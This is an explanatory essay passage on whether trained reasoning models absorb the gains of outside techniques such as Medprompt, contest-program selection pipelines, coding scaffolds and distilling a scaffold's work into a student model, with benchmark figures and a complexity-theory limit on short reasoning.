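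This comparison alone doesn't prove that o1-preview absorbed Medprompt's techniques, because it may also know more medicine than GPT-4 Turbo. Better evidence comes from adding Medprompt's parts to o1-preview one at a time. Five solved examples lowered its MedQA score, and examples were neutral or harmful on most of the other benchmarks, but majority voting still helped on every benchmark. The model had absorbed the written reasoning, but voting needs several independent attempts, which a single run can't provide.

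Computation still costs money after a technique is built into a model. Nori and colleagues estimated that answering all 1,273 MedQA questions cost about $5 at 88% accuracy, $50 at 92% and $500 at 96%. The cheapest system was GPT-4o with a few examples in the prompt, and the most expensive was o1-preview with a vote over five answers.

### A selection pipeline that o3 did without

The clearest case of reinforcement learning replacing a hand-built technique comes from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, OpenAI trained a version of o1 called o1-ioi and built a pipeline around it:

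1. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem.
2. It also wrote test inputs, and the pipeline grouped programs that gave the same outputs on them.
3. The pipeline ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests.
4. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest parts.

This system scored 213 points out of 600. Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored about 156, so careful selection added nearly 60 points. The later model o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, with a much simpler selection rule. OpenAI sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to produce.

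During its reasoning, o3 often wrote a second, slow but simple program, ran both programs on small inputs, and compared the results. Nobody had designed this step for it, and it serves some of the same purpose as the old pipeline's tests.

But o3 had more training than o1-ioi and may simply have written better programs. Its result shows that a stronger model could win gold without elaborate selection. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives no score for o3 with o1-ioi's selection pipeline, so it is unclear whether that pipeline would have improved o3's result.

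### Minimal scaffolds for repairing software

Coding scaffolds show a similar pattern. The minimal mini-SWE-agent has only about 100 lines of code and leaves most decisions to the model. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the much richer OpenHands beat it on SWE-bench Verified by 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet but by only 0.8 points with Claude Opus 4.5 (77.6% against 76.8%, or four issues out of 500). Anthropic's own scaffold scored 80.9% with Opus 4.5.

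These entries come from different sources with different settings. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold scored 76.8% with extended reasoning and 74.4% with medium reasoning. This 2.4-point difference is three times the gap between mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. Guo and colleagues attribute the lead of companies' own scaffolds to how those scaffolds are designed, but they warn that the scores aren't controlled comparisons.

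The gap between scaffolds will also shrink because the best models are close to the maximum score on this benchmark. They scored 95% to 97% by July 2026, according to Kaliaperumal, so even a perfect scaffold could add only 3 to 5 points.

If models have absorbed what the richer scaffolds provided, they seem to have done so mainly for this kind of task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work through a command line, Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds. The median difference between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds was 13.6 points.

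### Students trained on a scaffold's work

Successive model releases differ in too many ways to show what a model can absorb. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested distillation under controlled conditions. Their teacher was a small model trained on correct solutions and placed in a scaffold. They trained a student of the same size on records of the teacher's work, then tested it without the scaffold.

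The model had to do two tasks. One was to write 64 brackets of four kinds so that every bracket closed properly. The other was Sokoban, in which it had to push a box onto a target in a five-by-five grid. Each task had familiar test cases and unfamiliar ones, which had different bracket frequencies in the first task and longer solutions in Sokoban.

One scaffold was a form of backtracking. After each proposed step, a verifier estimates the chance $V$ that the model will finish successfully. The scaffold then takes the step back with probability

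$$\max\left(\varepsilon,\ 1 - \frac{V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small minimum. If a step lowers the chance of success from 80% to 20%, the scaffold retracts it 75% of the time. The other scaffold was A* search, which keeps a list of reachable positions and repeatedly explores the most promising one. The model's role was to pick the two best moves from each position.

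Student models the same size as the teacher never matched its performance. Students trained only on the records did worse than the original small model, while those that started from the original model and continued training on the records performed about as well as it did. Training for longer, using 20 times as many records and changing their format didn't close the gap.

**Model size.** Larger students did better. With backtracking on Sokoban, the largest students outperformed their teacher. With A* search, the gap between student and teacher fell from 65 points to 13 as the students grew, but no student matched the teacher. The teacher was always built on the small model, so a large student that outperforms it may gain little from further training on its outputs but could still improve with a scaffold built around the large student itself.

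**Complexity of the scaffold.** Gai and colleagues also tried a simpler rule for the bracket task, in which the scaffold deleted the last four brackets whenever a verifier found a mistake, and the model then tried again. On familiar cases, the best student scored 97.0%, close to the 99.6% of a teacher with a perfect verifier, but the original model already scored 94.7%, so there was little to absorb. On unfamiliar cases, the best student scored 68.0%, compared with 65.0% for the original model and 87.3% for the teacher. Even this student needed a small program to delete the brackets when it signalled to go back.

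**Length of reasoning.** In a third task, models simplified arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, one operation per step. Models that had learned to write only the first few steps before answering did badly alone but well in a scaffold that checked every step. Once they had learned to write 19 of the 20 steps, they did as well without the scaffold as with it. The checker had access to the correct next step, which a real scaffold usually wouldn't have.

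The same pattern appeared with a real language model on competition mathematics. The scaffold had Qwen3-1.7B write several solutions, merge them into new ones, and repeat this until one remained. With 85 calls to the model, it solved 43.6% of the problems, up from about 31% with a single call. A student model of the same size levelled off near 36%, so it kept less than half of the gain. Training all of the student's weights instead of a small added set made little difference. A 4-billion-parameter student scored higher than the teacher, but a model of that size is already better at mathematics.

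Records of the scaffold's work can also be too long to learn from. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to write proofs, showed a clear gain from this kind of merging only when it made 40 calls. Those 40 calls produced records of about 1.4 million tokens per problem, more than five times what the model can read at once.

### A limit for short reasoning

Gai and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption, that no student of a certain kind can replace the scaffold on one problem. The problem is to decide whether a network of one-way roads contains a route from town $s$ to town $t$. The model inside the scaffold answers only whether a road leads directly from $u$ to $v$. The scaffold keeps a list of the towns it has reached and queries the model about roads leading out of them until it finds no new towns. With $N$ towns, it needs at most $N^2$ queries and memory proportional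 to $N$.

The student must instead answer from the whole map, after writing at most $c\log_2(n+1)$ tokens of reasoning (rounded up), where $n$ is the input length and $c$ is a constant. For a map of 1,000 towns, $n$ is about a million, so with $c=1$ the student may write up to 20 tokens. The scaffold may ask up to a million questions.

The proof relies on two classes of problems. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains those that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if its size grows no faster than a power of the input length. Its gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer (the type of network behind these models) with a fixed number of layers can't solve anything outside this class in one pass. $\mathsf{NL}$ contains the problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it always guesses the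 right next step. Most researchers believe that some problems in $\mathsf{NL}$ lie outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, but nobody has proved it. The theorem assumes that they do. The proof then goes as follows:

1. If the student can choose among $k$ different tokens, the number of texts it could write is at most $k(n+1)^{c\log_2 k}$. This grows only as a power of $n$.
2. One circuit can therefore check all of these texts at the same time and accept if any of them is a valid piece of reasoning that ends in "yes". This adds only two layers, so the student's reasoning doesn't take it outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.
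3. A very simple circuit can turn any problem in $\mathsf{NL}$ into a question about routes. The towns stand for the possible states of the machine, and the roads stand for its legal steps.
4. If the student could answer every question about routes, circuits in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ could therefore solve every problem in $\mathsf{NL}$, which contradicts the assumption.

The limit doesn't apply to a student that is allowed to write much longer reasoning. Current reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, and a long enough chain of reasoning can carry out a search like the scaffold's. The theorem also concerns maps of every size, so it doesn't rule out a model that handles all maps up to some fixed size.

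For the same reason, the theorem explains the experiments only loosely. The students worked on puzzles of a fixed size, which a large enough network could always solve. In the theorem, making the network wider doesn't help if the number of layers stays the same, but the larger students in the experiments often had more layers too. The theorem does establish that a model able to perform every step of a search may be unable to perform the whole search in a single pass.

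### Distillation through corrections

In *Harness-Zero*, a same-size student did match its scaffolded teacher. Ye and colleagues used the guided review from their self-correction experiments to produce training records. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, worked in a minimal scaffold with only a command line. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed its steps, using notes adapted from a specialised scaffold for each of three kinds of task, and rewrote bad steps as lightly as possible with actions available to the student. Ye and colleagues then fine-tuned the student on these records and removed the reviewer and the notes. These are the success rates in percent:

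| System | Spreadsheets | Work across apps | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, minimal scaffold | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Original model, specialised scaffold | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| Separately distilled models, minimal scaffold | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |
| One model distilled for all three, minimal scaffold | 47.0 | 39.3 | 21.0 | 35.8 |

The separately distilled models did about as well on average as the original model with the specialised scaffold, and used far fewer tokens. The 2.6-point difference is within the noise, since each test had at most 100 tasks or scenarios. Distillation worked least well in chemistry, where the scaffold supplied knowledge of reactions as well as procedures.

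The student's score depended more on how the training records were made than on how many of them ended in success. In chemistry, GPT-5.6 Sol's own solutions succeeded on 52% of the training tasks, but the student trained on them scored 12%. Sol succeeded more often in the specialised scaffold, but the student trained on those records fell to 3% because it kept calling tools it no longer had. A reviewer who knew the answers produced almost perfect records, but the student trained on them scored 15%. When the records were made with the notes instead of the answers, the student scored 30%.

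These results are compatible with those of Gai and colleagues. The distilled student still works in many steps with a computer that runs its commands, so it doesn't have to fit the whole procedure into one pass. It mostly had to learn habits such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it. It also learned from corrections by a much stronger model, although Sol's corrections without the notes didn't help in chemistry.

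### New techniques in place of absorbed ones

Absorption reduces the measured gain from a particular technique, but it does not necessarily reduce the total gain from outside techniques. If a model absorbs 15 points of a 20-point gain and people then invent a technique that adds another 15, outside techniques still add 20 points.

Outside techniques can still help models that have been trained to reason. A few months after OpenAI reported that o3 needed no elaborate selection in programming contests, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) described a selection pipeline much like those used before o3. It generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from them in rotation. OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IOI with this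 pipeline. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes models that were fine-tuned and trained with reinforcement learning for these contests, but still used an outside loop called GenCorrect to refine their programs repeatedly. QED-Nano was also trained with reinforcement learning, in its case to write proofs, and a scaffold still raised its score on one set of proof problems from 40.0% to 56.9%, using about 22 times as many tokens.

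So the objection is right that outside techniques remain useful after reasoning training. We don't know whether their total value is rising or falling, because these studies use different models and tasks. Finding out would require testing each new model both on its own and in the best system anyone can build around it, using tasks that are still hard for both.

### What training can't supply

Some of what a scaffold provides isn't behaviour, so a model can't absorb it. For example, training can teach a model to look up a share price, but it can't tell the model what the price will be tomorrow. Nori and colleagues accordingly expected that models like o1-preview would still benefit from access to outside information.

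Permissions also have to be enforced outside the model. A model can learn to request approval before it deletes a file, but this protects the file only if the model does so every time. A scaffold can block the command even when the model doesn't request approval. Guo and colleagues list handling approvals among a scaffold's functions, along with isolating programs, storing the state of a task and undoing failed changes.

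Running several copies of a model also requires a program outside the model. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to work with multiple agents, and the model's Ultra mode starts extra agents by itself, according to Kaliaperumal. The model may have learned when to divide a task, but OpenAI's service still has to run the copies and pass messages between them, even though this looks like built-in behaviour to a customer.

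A model can learn to run an external check, but it still needs the tool that performs it. On 60 of the chemistry tasks in Ye and colleagues' study, the original model checked its proposed molecules with a chemistry program only when it had the specialised scaffold. The distilled model ran the check on all 60 without that scaffold, though the chemistry program still had to be installed on the computer.
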